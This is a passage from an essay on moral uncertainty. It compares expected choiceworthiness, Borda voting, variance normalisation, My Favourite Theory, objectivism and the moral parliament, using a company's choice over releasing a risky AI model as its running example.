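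Carr's preferred solution is to divide credence among hypotheses about how choiceworthy the options really are relative to one another, rather than among whole theories. The hypotheses might be that release is acceptable but not praiseworthy, that it is wrong but not evil, or that it is monstrous. Each hypothesis already includes the comparison, so the agent doesn't have to work it out afterwards. The company would have to replace "10% credence in lexical priority" with a credence that selling this model now is monstrous. A board could at least discuss whether it is monstrous, though some directors might find that question no easier to answer.

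### Treating the lexical theory as a ranking

MacAskill and colleagues use voting methods when values can't be compared across theories. For theories that only rank options, they recommend the Borda rule. An option's score on a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The agent multiplies each score by their credence in that theory, then adds up the results for each option.

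MacAskill and colleagues support the rule with the case of Julia, a judge who is confident that a murder suspect is innocent. A crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can convict, call for a retrial, or acquit, and has credence in three theories:

- 35% in a theory that ranks the options convict, retrial, acquit.
- 34% in one that ranks them retrial, acquit, convict.
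- 31% in one that ranks them acquit, retrial, convict.

Convicting is the option most likely to be right, but a retrial is almost as likely to be right and is certain to be at least second best. The Borda rule therefore selects the retrial.

They prefer the Borda rule to rules that choose whichever option beats every other in head-to-head contests. Under all such rules, becoming more confident in a theory can perversely lead the agent to choose an option that the theory ranks lower. This cannot happen under the Borda rule.

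With three options, first place is worth 2 points, second place 0 and third place −2. The company's totals are:

| Option | Balancing (90%) | Lexical (10%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2 | −2 | 1.6 |
| Restrict | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay | −2 | 2 | −1.6 |

Release wins. It would win at any credence in the lexical theory below 50%, and Delay would win at any above.

Restrict never beats both other options, although it seems the natural compromise. At exactly 50%, all three tie. MacAskill and colleagues accept such a tie when two equally likely theories rank three options in opposite orders. They regard a preference for the middle option as a kind of risk aversion, which they don't build into MEC.

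That defence works for two bare rankings, but the balancing theory also measures the gaps between options. It puts Restrict 1 point below Release and 6.5 above Delay, while the Borda rule treats these gaps as equal. MacAskill and colleagues reject using the rule for theories that measure the gaps. This repair therefore assumes that the lexical theory is a bare ranking and that the company should treat the balancing theory as one too.

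The result can also depend on an option that nobody would choose. At 45% credence in the lexical theory, Release wins among the original three options. Suppose the company could also delay but keep the model on badly secured servers, at a risk of 0.5 in 1,000. Adding this option makes Delay win, because both theories now rank one more option below it. MacAskill and colleagues are unsure how serious this kind of problem is. Ranking the options among all conceivable acts would avoid it, but nobody could work out those scores.

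### Giving each theory equal influence

MacAskill and colleagues "very tentatively" endorse a method for mixed cases that keeps the balancing theory's gaps. It uses Borda scores for a theory that only ranks options and ordinary scores for one that measures the gaps between them, and rescales both sets to have the same variance. Variance measures how spread out the scores are, as the average squared distance from their mean. To rescale each set, we subtract its mean from each score and divide by its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. We then average the theories' scores as in MEC.

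The balancing scores have a mean of 4.67 and a standard deviation of about 3.33. The lexical theory's Borda scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.63.

| Option | Balancing, rescaled | Lexical, rescaled | Average at 10% credence in the lexical theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.85 | −1.22 | 0.64 |
| Restrict | 0.55 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Delay | −1.40 | 1.22 | −1.14 |

Release still ranks first at 10% credence in the lexical theory, but Restrict ranks first from about 20% and Delay from about 61%. This seems more reasonable than a jump from Release to Delay at 50%. Restrict does well because it loses little value on the balancing theory and is safer than Release.

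Equal variance aims to give theories with equal credence equal influence on the decision. An older proposal by Ted Lockhart gives every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. MacAskill and colleagues object to this with the case of Sophie, who could lie to a murderer at the door to save her family. She has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose worst possible outcome is 10 billion people living in agony, and 1% in an absolutist theory that puts nearly every act at the top or bottom of its scale. If we match the two scales across all possible choices, lying becomes as bad on absolutism as 10 billion lives of agony are on utilitarianism. Sophie must then tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism is far below 1%.

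They also give two formal arguments for variance. The first is that a theory that scored every option equally would have no influence on a decision, so we can measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from uniform. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation. The second uses the idea of voting power. If we don't know how credence will be distributed, equal variance is the only scaling on which a tiny increase in a theory's credence improves the decision by the same amount for every theory, judged by that theory's own standards.

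In the release example, equalising the variances and using Lockhart's method give nearly the same results. If Lockhart's method compares only the three available options, the thresholds are about 21% and 63%. How we represent the lexical theory matters more. If we replace its Borda scores with the sizes of the risks (−5, −1 and 0) and equalise the variances, Restrict wins from about 14% to 81%, because its score under the lexical theory is now much closer to Delay's than to Release's.

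The thresholds also depend on how we count options. If the company listed ten possible dates for ending the delay as ten separate options, Restrict's range would shrink from 20–61% to about 46–50%. MacAskill and colleagues propose giving each option a size, which is divided when the option is split. If the ten delays together count for a third, as the single delay did, the original thresholds return. This method still requires someone to judge how much of the space of possible actions each option takes up.

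Baker uses an example to show that rescaling stops MEC from reflecting how much is at stake according to each theory. Imagine someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of what we owe the global poor and in Dudeism, a religion modelled on the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose main teaching is to take it easy. This person should surely put much more effort into helping others than into bowling, but after rescaling, Dudeism gets as much weight as Singer's view.

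The release example shows the same insensitivity. If we divide every risk and every investor point by 1,000, the decision is about a minor product with a 5-in-a-million risk. The balancing scores shrink to 0.0075, 0.0065 and 0, but the rescaled scores and the thresholds stay the same. This method would therefore not require a company to be more cautious about a 5-in-1,000 risk of mass casualties than about a 5-in-a-million risk.

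MacAskill and colleagues can reply that they recommend equal variance only for theories that cannot be compared, where there is no fact about which has more at stake. They argue that equal variance is not how theories really compare. For example, a utilitarian theory that counts only humans and another that also counts animals should agree about the value of a human life, but rescaling would make human lives count for less on the theory that includes animals. Singer's view can be compared, so they would not rescale it.

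The defence works only if the company believes the lexical and balancing theories are incomparable. Many people would give the lexical theory extra weight at 10% credence because they think wrongly endangering the public would be much worse than wrongly disappointing investors. Anyone who thinks this has already compared the theories and has a reason not to equalise them.

### Using both scales

Under the third repair, the theories are comparable, and the agent divides their credence between two ways of comparing them. MacAskill and colleagues apply it to Doug's Lie, in which a 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying stops Doug from telling a lie that would save ten lives. In the original calculation, saving a life matters equally on both theories, which makes lying infinitely bad on absolutism. If the theories instead agree about how wrong a lie is, saving ten lives is infinitely important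 on utilitarianism, because it outweighs the lie.

If Doug gives a share *s* of his 99% credence in utilitarianism to the version that agrees with absolutism about lying, there is a 99% × *s* chance that telling the lie is infinitely good and a 1% chance that it is infinitely bad. If *s* is above 1/99, the first chance is greater, so he should lie and save the ten people.

For the company, let *r* be its credence in a version of the balancing theory on which endangering the public is as bad as it is on the lexical theory. The other 90% − *r* stays with the version that agrees about investor commitments. It helps to use pairs of numbers, in which the first entry outranks the second. On the lexical theory, each 1-in-1,000 of risk subtracts 1 from the first entry. The balancing theory subtracts only half a point, so we double its scores to make the theories match, and they become large enough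 to belong in the first entry too. The first entries are:

| Option | Balancing theory, matched on endangerment (*r*) | Lexical theory (10%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 15 | −5 | 15*r* − 0.5 |
| Restrict | 13 | −1 | 13*r* − 0.1 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Delay wins if *r* is below about 0.77%, Restrict wins from there to 20%, and Release wins above 20%. The lower threshold is 1/117 of the company's credence in balancing, close to Doug's 1/99. So the company delays only if it is almost certain that the theories agree about investors rather than about endangerment. If it split its balancing credence evenly between the two versions, *r* would be 45% and it would release the model.

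This repair still takes the size of the risks into account and allows any of the three options to be chosen, but the stakes are now infinite on both sides. The version of the balancing theory that agrees about investors can only break ties, even if it holds nearly 90% of the credence. The thresholds for *r* are one thirteenth of the credence in the lexical theory and twice that credence, so a company with one-in-a-billion credence in lexical priority would still have to delay if *r* were small enough.

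The company also has little basis for choosing *r*, because the two versions of the balancing theory give the same verdicts for the same reasons, as a theory and its amplifications do. A company that was unsure only how two duties relate now has to decide how confident it is that promises to investors matter infinitely more than they do on the lexical theory.

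## Following the most credible theory, or ignoring moral uncertainty

A company that finds every common scale arbitrary could stop combining the theories and act on the one it thinks most likely to be true. Philosophers call this rule My Favourite Theory. Edward Gracely, a sceptic about comparing theories, recommended it in 1996, and Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended it in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014). A similar rule, My Favourite Option, selects the option most likely to be right, measured by the total credence in the theories that rank it first.

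Both rules select Release in the release example. The company gives the balancing theory 90% credence, so Release has a 90% chance of being right. The company can apply either rule without knowing how much a point on the balancing theory is worth on the lexical theory, or whether numbers can represent the lexical theory at all.

My Favourite Theory needs extra rules to handle ties. At a balancing weight of exactly 0.75, Release and Restrict both score 6.25, so the simple rule permits either, even though the lexical theory ranks Restrict higher. In Gustafsson and Torpman's version, the next most credible theory breaks the tie. Theories can also tie in credence. MacAskill and colleagues imagine John, who has equal credence in a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life one. He follows the pro-life view on Wednesday and sabotages an abortion clinic, then follows the pro-choice view on Thursday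 and punishes himself for it. Gustafsson and Torpman prevent this by barring him from switching to the theory he violated most recently.

### Counting theories

Which theory is most credible depends on how finely the company divides them. Suppose it splits its 90% credence in balancing equally among twelve versions, with weights from 0.45 to 0.56 in steps of 0.01. Each version gets 7.5%, so the lexical theory, at 10%, becomes the most credible, and under this rule the company must delay. Yet all twelve versions rank Release first, and the company is as confident as before that Release is right.

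The company might then notice that lexical theorists disagree about whether a mass-casualty event means 100 deaths or 1,000. If it splits the 10% into 5% for each version, the balancing variants are again the most credible theories, and the company releases the model.

Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two theories as versions of the same one only if you are certain that you will never face a choice where they prescribe different things. This makes the counting less arbitrary, but it divides theories very finely. Theories with weights of 0.50 and 0.51 give different verdicts on accepting an extra 1-in-1,000 risk for 0.505 points of investor commitments, and a company can hardly be certain that it will never face that choice. If the company spreads its 90% credence smoothly over a range of weights, no exact weight has any credence above zero. An undivided lexical theory is then the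 most credible theory even if its credence is one in a billion, which is as bad as swamping under MEC.

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with Tracy, who has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism. She doesn't know how much extra weight prioritarians should give to the worse off, so her 98% is spread over 98 versions of the theory at 1% each. All 98 favour an equal distribution of some resources over an unequal one with a slightly larger total. But utilitarianism is the single theory she finds most credible, so if she follows it she must choose the unequal distribution, which she is 98% sure is wrong.

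Gustafsson (2022) replies to this objection in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*. If the objection assumes that Tracy should do what is probably right, it relies on My Favourite Option, which has its own problems. If it assumes that the 98 versions belong together, there must be a correct way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can adopt it. That is a fair answer, but the company can't use a correct grouping until somebody supplies one. Gustafsson adds that a bias against finely divided theories may be justified, because needing an arbitrary number is a defect in a theory. But if the company agrees, its 90% credence in balancing should already take that defect into account.

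Tarsney has suggested grouping theories that share a scale. The agent would find the most credible group and maximise expected choiceworthiness within it. The twelve balancing variants all count investor points in the same way, so together they have 90% and the company releases. If the lexical theory shares their scale too, however, there is only one group and the rule turns into MEC. The company would have to settle the question about common scales that it had hoped to avoid. (A moral parliament, the subject of the next section, gives the balancing variants 90% of the delegates however finely the company divides them.)

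My Favourite Option handles Tracy and the twelve variants, but its recommendation can depend on how finely the company describes its options. Suppose the company could release the model in ten ways, under different customer contracts, and ten equally likely variants of balancing each favour a different one. Each way of releasing has a 9% chance of being right and Delay has a 10% chance, so My Favourite Option recommends Delay.

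Gustafsson and Torpman pointed out that the rule can also produce cyclic choices. Suppose someone has one-third credence in each of three theories, which rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. In a choice between two options, A is more likely to be right than B, B than C, and C than A. A person following the rule would pay a little to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, ending up with the original option and less money.

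### What the favourites leave out

How much is at stake doesn't affect the choice under either rule. At 51% credence in the balancing theory, the company must choose Release over Restrict to gain one balancing point, despite a 49% credence that safety has lexical priority. At 49% credence in balancing, it must switch to Delay. It never chooses Restrict, because neither theory ranks Restrict first.

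Spreading the company's credence over more realistic weights doesn't solve this. Suppose the company has 40% credence in weights below 0.75, 35% in weights from 0.75 to 7, 15% in weights above 7, and 10% in the lexical theory. Release has a 40% chance of being right, Restrict 35% and Delay 25%, so My Favourite Option selects Release. But Restrict ranks first or second on all of these theories, while Release ranks last on the lexical theory and on any weight above 2.

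Gustafsson replies that complaints about stakes presuppose a common scale. If nobody can say whether more is at stake on one theory than on the other, the rules don't leave anything out. This is a reasonable defence for a sceptic about intertheoretic comparisons. Gustafsson's later argument against My Favourite Theory matters because it doesn't compare values across theories, so this defence doesn't answer it.

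Suppose a company has 50% credence in each of two theories, A and B, and is about to read a philosophical argument that will raise its credence in one of them to 60%. It doesn't yet know which. It will then choose between a compromise worth 4 on both theories and a bold option worth 5 on the newly favoured theory and 1 on the other. If it follows My Favourite Theory, it will choose the bold option either way.

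If A is true, there is a 60% chance that the new argument favours A. On theory A, the company's plan of always being bold is worth (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 1) = 3.4, while always compromising is worth 4. The figures for B are the same. So the company can tell before reading the argument that its plan is worse than compromising *whichever theory is true*.

The options in this example oddly depend on which theory the argument favours, but Gustafsson gives a longer example in which they don't. The company could also commit in advance to compromising, though Gustafsson objects that it would then be ignoring moral evidence that arrived later. My Favourite Option has the same problem, as do the Borda rule and equal variance if they consider only the available options. MEC avoids it if the agent keeps the same exchange rate between theories throughout, even an arbitrary one. Gustafsson, who once defended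 My Favourite Theory, now thinks MEC might be the best approach we have.

### Objectivism about moral uncertainty

Some philosophers think that credences in moral theories make no difference to what anyone ought to do. On this view, which we can call objectivism, the company ought to delay if the lexical theory is true and release if the balancing theory is true, whatever the company believes.

Objectivists can still take uncertainty about facts into account. *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (Harman 2015) gives the example of Barbara, a police officer who has promised to practise at a shooting range but thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the target. She shouldn't shoot. In another example, Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90% sure that he should, but he has been listening to a speaker who says that teaching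 a woman to drive is a grave wrong, and he has 10% credence in that view. If the supposed wrong is grave enough, MEC requires Bob to break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach Sue, and that she could reasonably resent a refusal even if she knew his reason.

The company, like Bob, has divided credences. If Harman is right, its 10% credence in lexical priority does not affect what it ought to do, but the 0.5% risk of a mass-casualty event does, just as the possible cleaner affects what Barbara ought to do.

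Harman's main argument is about blame. Max works for a Mafia "family" and is certain that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people when the family's finances are at stake. If what people ought to do depends on their moral credences, Max ought to kill. Harman holds that people are not to blame for doing what they ought to do given their beliefs, so Max would be blameless, which is very hard to accept. A woman who gives her husband poison, with every reason to think it is medicine, is blameless because she doesn't know what it is, whereas Max knows that he is killing innocent people.

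In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden asks why we would want an "ought" that depends on moral uncertainty. We want one that depends on factual uncertainty partly because we may be unable to discover the facts. But basic moral truths may be *a priori*, so people could in principle discover them by thinking. Ignorance of facts also often excuses people. Hedden doubts that moral ignorance does, and argues that even if it does, an excuse doesn't make an act right. A brutal childhood may lessen an attacker's blame for an assault, but there is no sense in which he ought to have committed it.

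The remaining reason to hedge between moral theories is that people need guidance. Hedden replies that wanting guidance about how to hedge is a kind of fetishism, a charge Brian Weatherson also makes. The charge is that good people care about honesty, their friends and the welfare of others, whereas someone who hedges tries to minimise expected wrongness, whatever wrongness turns out to be.

### Replies to the objectivists

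The charge of fetishism has little force against the company. Its directors can worry about killing people and about breaking promises without caring about wrongness in the abstract. MacAskill and colleagues argue that a good person cares about both, and note that even Weatherson allows people to avoid an act because it might be cowardly. *Moral uncertainty and fetishistic motivation* (Sepielli 2016) denies that hedging requires caring about wrongness in the abstract, and also that such caring is bad. It adds that the quality of someone's motives doesn't settle whether they ought to hedge.

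Even if moral truths are discoverable in principle, that is also little help to a company that has to decide before its launch date. The company is in the same position as someone betting on the thousandth digit of π, which can be calculated but which the bettor doesn't know.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that objectivism can't explain why people should pay to learn more about morality. Suppose Susan, the doctor with one vial and two patients, could pay $5 for a letter from her future self explaining what she had concluded about chimpanzees after long reflection. She should surely buy it. But if only humans count, it would be better to keep the $5 and treat Anne, and if chimpanzees count fully, it would be better to keep it and treat Charlotte. Hedden could answer that the letter makes Susan more likely to treat the right patient. It does, but she needs it only because she is morally uncertain,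 and objectivists say that moral uncertainty makes no difference to what she ought to do.

Weatherson also raises a regress objection. Someone unsure about morality can be unsure how to handle that uncertainty, then how to handle the new uncertainty, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people may be able to doubt any given level without being able to doubt every level at once, and that they soon lose track of what the higher levels mean. They add that anyone with a theory of rational choice faces the same difficulty.

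Another objection applies directly to Restrict, because it is wrong on both of the company's theories. Michael Zimmerman holds that conscientious people never deliberately do what they believe is wrong. MacAskill and colleagues defend a weaker rule, that conscientious people never choose something they believe is wrong *over something they believe is right*. Susan follows this rule when she splits the vial, since she has no idea which patient she should treat. But a company with 90% credence in balancing may well believe that Release is right, in which case choosing Restrict would break even the weaker rule.

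Harman's argument about blame is the hardest to answer. MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone is no excuse, and that Hitler would be to blame even if he was sure he was right. They think Susan has an excuse because she did her best to find out what was right. But Harman supposes that Max, too, has thought a normal amount about morality and taken the arguments against him seriously, and has concluded that other people have fallen for a "wimpy" morality.

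Sepielli (2017), in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, answers Harman by arguing that the relevant credences are the ones people *ought* to have, rather than the ones they actually have. Max ought not to be certain that loyalty justifies murder, and Bob probably ought to have much less than 10% credence in the speaker's view. Acting on the right credences is then a person's best attempt to do what they have objective reason to do. This answers the case of Max, but under MEC the speaker's view could still outweigh the other views Bob has credence in.

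### A company with the wrong priority rule

Suppose public safety in fact has lexical priority, but the company is sincerely certain of the balancing theory and releases its model. The views differ on whether the company acted as it should have and whether it is to blame.

| View | What the company ought to have done | Is it to blame for the release? |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option | Release | the rules don't cover blame |
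| MEC, as MacAskill and colleagues defend it | Release, if its actual credences are what count | not if it did its best to find out what was right |
| MEC with the credences it ought to have had, following Sepielli | Delay, if it should have given lexical priority enough credence | depends on whether the release fitted those credences |
| Harman's objectivism | Delay | yes, because it knew about the danger |
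| Hedden's objectivism | Delay | perhaps, but an excuse wouldn't make the release right |

The company is in some ways like Max. Its directors knew the model might kill many people, and they sold it partly for the sake of those whose money they held. The cases differ greatly in degree, since Max kills people for certain and the company imposes a 0.5% risk. But if Harman is right, the directors can't defend themselves by saying they sincerely thought the commitments to investors were weighty enough.

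The same reasoning applies if the balancing theory is true and the company delays because it is certain that safety comes first. The company still wrongs its investors despite its sincerity, though few people would blame it as severely.

Objectivism is more useful for judging the company afterwards than for helping it decide. A board that tries to follow the true theory can only follow the one it believes, so a board with 90% credence in balancing will probably release the model, as it would under My Favourite Theory. But the people exposed to the risk have good reason to want a standard that doesn't depend on the company's opinion of its duties.

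## The moral parliament: delegates who vote and make deals

At 10% credence, the lexical theory has no influence on a company that follows only the theory it finds most likely, and total control over one that averages across theories and counts the lexical theory's stakes as infinite. The moral parliament is meant to give the theory roughly a tenth of the influence. The decision-maker imagines a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it. The delegates make deals and vote, and the decision-maker does what they decide.

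Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. His blog post *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (Bostrom, 2009) presented it as a metaphor that was probably not exactly correct. In his example, someone with 10% credence in total utilitarianism and 90% in egoism might donate part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise live selfishly. The utilitarian delegates give way on most issues to win the one they care about most.

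Bostrom left much of the procedure open. Dewey (2014), in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, invited readers of the forum LessWrong to work out the details together, and quoted a comment in which Bostrom ruled out blackmail between delegates but had no rule for setting the agenda. The first formal treatment came from Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Their preferred version works like this:

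1. Each theory gets seats in proportion to the agent's credence in it. A hundred seats are enough if the credences are whole percentages.
2. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise.
3. Each delegate votes for one option, believing that a lottery will pick the winner and that an option's chance equals its share of the votes. This is *proportional-chances voting*.
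4. There is no lottery. The option with the most votes wins.

The imagined lottery protects minorities. Heitzig and Simmons (2020) point out in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* that under majority rule, 51 delegates can ignore the other 49, so a group's power isn't proportional to its seats. In a lottery among 100 delegates, each vote adds one percentage point to an option's chance of winning, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with a small minority. Deciding by the vote count instead of actually holding the lottery avoids the risk of choosing something that almost every delegate opposed. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that this deceives the delegates. Real politicians would notice the deception, but we can assume that imaginary delegates don't.

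Newberry and Ord illustrate the procedure with Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Forty of her delegates count only human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Thirty count the welfare of vertebrates and favour the clams. Twenty think eating pork is always wrong, and ten count the welfare of all animals, including clams. My Favourite Theory selects the pie and My Favourite Option selects the clams. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, which few delegates rank first but none strongly opposes. Their judgment is informal, since the example gives no numbers for how strongly delegates prefer each meal.

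### Influence without a common scale

Each delegate judges options only by their own theory. Two delegates make a deal if both prefer it to no deal, just as a buyer and seller can agree on the price of a house without comparing how much each will benefit. Multiplying the balancing scores by 100 changed the recommendation under MEC, but it wouldn't change how any delegate votes or which deals they accept.

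Delegates need more than their theory's ranking of the options, because they have to compare Restrict with a lottery between Delay and Release. Delegates for the company's lexical theory can do this by comparing total risk.

Seats depend only on credence, so a theory doesn't get more of them if its stakes are infinite. If the lexical delegates assign a mass-casualty event a loss of ω points, or ω², they still have ten votes. A theory with one-in-a-billion credence would get one seat in a parliament of a billion. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) calls the underlying principle "Proportional Say", meaning that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the scale of its scores.

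Stakes still affect how delegates use their votes, because they can concede what matters little to them in return for what matters more, but only if they have something to trade. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, considers someone who is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong. With only two options, the delegates have no compromise to offer. Eating meat has a 90% chance in the imagined lottery and wins when the votes are counted. If Restrict weren't available, the company's parliament would likewise choose Release by 90 votes to 10, however grave the lexical delegates thought the danger was. In a single choice between two options, the parliament is no more sensitive to stakes than My Favourite Option.

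### Ten lexical delegates and ninety balancing delegates

With all three options available, the company's delegates have something to negotiate about. Without a deal, ten would vote for Delay and ninety for Release, so the delegates expect a 10% chance of Delay and a 90% chance of Release.

The lexical delegates would much rather have Restrict, which carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, than the lottery, which carries a risk of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 in 1,000. The balancing delegates refuse to agree to Restrict because they value it at only 6.5 points and the lottery at 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75.

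If the credence in the lexical theory is *c*, the lottery is worth 7.5 × (1 − *c*) to the balancing delegates. Restrict is worth 6.5 to them, so they will accept it only when *c* is above about 13.3%, which leaves them less than an 87% chance of getting Release. The lexical delegates prefer Restrict to the lottery until *c* passes 80%, when the lottery becomes safer. So for any credence between 13.3% and 80%, both sides would be better off with Restrict than with no deal.

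At 10%, the delegates can still agree on a mixture. The ten lexical delegates could offer to vote for Restrict if some of the balancing delegates did the same.

| Votes | Risk in the expected lottery | Value to the balancing delegates | Both sides gain? | Option with the most votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal: 10 Delay, 90 Release | 4.5 in 1,000 | 6.75 | – | Release |
| 13 Restrict, 87 Release | 4.48 in 1,000 | 7.37 | yes | Release |
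| 51 Restrict, 49 Release | 2.96 in 1,000 | 6.99 | yes | Restrict |
| 74 Restrict, 26 Release | 2.04 in 1,000 | 6.76 | yes | Restrict |
| 100 Restrict | 1 in 1,000 | 6.5 | no | Restrict |

Any deal with between 13 and 74 votes for Restrict benefits both sides. The company's choice depends on whether the number is above 50, which the procedure so far doesn't determine. Picking one deal from the range requires a theory of bargaining, the subject of the next section.

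Bostrom introduced the lottery to remove what he called the "artificial 50% threshold" of majority voting, but the threshold returns in the final count, where the option with the most votes wins. If the delegates agree on 13 votes for Restrict, the lexical delegates give up a 10% chance of Delay in exchange for a slightly safer lottery, and the company then releases the model. If they agree on 74, Restrict wins, and the balancing delegates lose the 26% chance of Release they thought they had kept.

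The deals also depend on delegates keeping their promises. A balancing delegate who has promised to vote for Restrict could gain by voting for Release instead, because each ballot shifts one percentage point of probability whatever the others do. Heitzig and Simmons observe that when voters are strategic, ordinary lottery methods ignore compromise options for this reason. One of the two alternatives they propose lets voters support a compromise on the condition that enough others do too.

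Heitzig and Simmons compared voting methods in over 2.5 million simulated decisions, scoring each voter's satisfaction from 0% for their least-liked option to 100% for their favourite. Average satisfaction was 57% when a randomly drawn ballot decided, 61% under their two methods and about 67% under most majority methods. Making compromise easier recovered part of the satisfaction lost by using a lottery. In an imaginary parliament, we can stipulate that delegates keep their word.

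### Compromises that averaging misses

Newberry and Ord argue that the parliament fits our intuitions about compromise better than MEC does. Suppose one option is excellent on one theory and barely tolerable on the other, a second is the reverse, and a third is fairly good on both. On a graph with one theory's scores on each axis, options that tie under MEC lie on a straight line, whose slope depends on the credences and the exchange rate between the theories. If the compromise falls below the line joining the two extreme options, MEC never chooses it, whatever the slope. If it falls just above that line, MEC chooses it only for a narrow range of slopes.

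We can see this by varying the investor points for Restrict. With a finite stand-in for the lexical theory, Restrict wins under MEC when the averaged weight is between 0.75 and 7. If Restrict scored only 2.5 points for honouring investor commitments, the range would shrink to between 1.875 and 2.5. Below 2 points, Restrict wouldn't win at any weight.

MEC can easily select Restrict at its actual score of 7 points, so the argument has little force in the release example. The argument is also weaker in general than it looks. Any compromise below the line is worse, on both theories, than some lottery between the two extremes. If delegates value a lottery at its average, the two sides will never both prefer such a compromise to the lottery they face without a deal. Newberry and Ord's voting rule would therefore not select the compromise either, unless the delegates dislike gambling.

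Greaves doubts that a taste for compromise favours bargaining over MEC. People want to hedge just as much when they are uncertain about facts, and bargaining between moral theories doesn't help with that. But the parliament does give the company a way to reach Restrict without the exchange rate between theories that MEC needs.

### The trouble with counting votes

The pretend lottery can also split the majority's vote. A participant in Dewey's discussion imagines that most theories make it very important to choose one of several similar options, but differ slightly over which is best. Their delegates believe that a vote for any of these options raises the chance of getting one of them, so they see no need to unite behind one. An option that nearly all of them think is terrible can then win with a small share of the votes.

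The example of the ten customer contracts, where My Favourite Option failed, is also a problem for the moral parliament. If nine balancing delegates favour each contract and the delegates make no deal, Delay wins with the ten lexical votes, although the other 90 delegates rank it last. Another participant suggested holding only votes between two options, or letting delegates approve several options.

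A real lottery would avoid this problem but would leave the decision to chance. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, consider a person with 10% credence that they should push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others. With a real lottery, this person would have a 10% chance of having to push him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They also consider taking the option most likely to win the lottery, on the ground that a theory about moral uncertainty is supposed to recommend a definite plan. They don't choose between the two versions.

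Heitzig and Simmons favour lotteries mainly for frequent, small decisions, where good and bad luck even out. They point out that few people would toss a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should rule the household, but that tossing one for each everyday decision would be better. Deciding whether to release a model that might kill thousands of people is more like the single toss to decide who rules the household.

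### Verdicts that go round in circles

A parliament's verdicts can form a cycle, as My Favourite Option's can, and Newberry and Ord consider this a major theoretical defect. Their example has the same pattern of three equally credible theories. The company's options fit this pattern if we add a theory of equal access, on which a powerful model should be available to everyone or, failing that, to no one.

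| Place | Lexical theory (1/3) | Balancing theory with *w* = 1 (1/3) | Equal-access theory (1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Delay | Restrict | Release |
| Second | Restrict | Release | Delay |
| Worst | Release | Delay | Restrict |

Two-thirds of the delegates prefer Delay to Restrict, two-thirds prefer Restrict to Release, and two-thirds prefer Release to Delay. Whichever option the company has chosen, two-thirds of the delegates would vote to replace it with another.

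The lexical and balancing theories can't produce this cycle by themselves, because neither ever ranks Restrict last. So a company that is unsure only about the priority of safety won't face the cycle, but one with wider moral doubts could.

Newberry and Ord think the defect is closely linked to the parliament's main advantage. Fixed seats stop a theory from gaining power by treating everything as at stake. But if the parliament takes decisions one at a time, fixed seats also stop it from taking into account that some delegates care far more about one decision than another. It can then make a series of choices that every theory ranks below some other available series. Settling everything in one vote would remove the problem, but nobody could work out the result.

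They connect this to a 2013 result by Nick Beckstead, a forerunner of the trilemma he later proved with Thomas. A parliament that is neither fanatical nor timid must sometimes give intransitive verdicts, so a better voting rule could not eliminate its cycles.

### No agreed constitution

MEC can use expected utility theory, but political theory has no comparable standard for how a parliament should work. Newberry and Ord concede that fully specifying the moral parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

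Voting theory limits what any constitution can achieve. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* applies a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. He proved that if a voting system doesn't use chance, follows every unanimous preference, and ranks any two options without regard to the others, it must let a single voter decide everything, which is the opposite of Proportional Say.

The word "parliament" also covers very different methods, so recommending a moral parliament gives little guidance until someone specifies the rules. As Newberry and Ord note, My Favourite Theory is a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. My Favourite Option corresponds to approval voting without deals, in which delegates vote for every option they find acceptable. MEC corresponds to range voting, in which delegates score each option and the highest total wins.

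### Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool

In 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities released the Moral Parliament Tool, software that lets people compare such rules. It helps donors divide a budget among charitable projects, and originally included 19 invented ones. Users fill the parliament with delegates for different *worldviews*, which combine moral theories with attitudes to risk. *Navigating donation dilemmas* (Clatterbuck, 2025) introduced customisable versions for other decisions.

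A worldview in the tool gives each kind of moral consideration, such as human welfare or justice, an importance from 0 to 1. Each project has a scale, which is how much value it would create if it succeeded, and percentages showing how its benefits are split among these considerations. The tool combines these figures with the project's chances of success to score each project on each worldview.

The user then chooses an allocation method. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* explains how the methods work. The table applies them by hand to the company's 10 lexical and 90 balancing delegates.

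| Method | How it decides | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | follows the worldview with the most delegates | Release |
| MEC | averages the scores | depends on the exchange rate |
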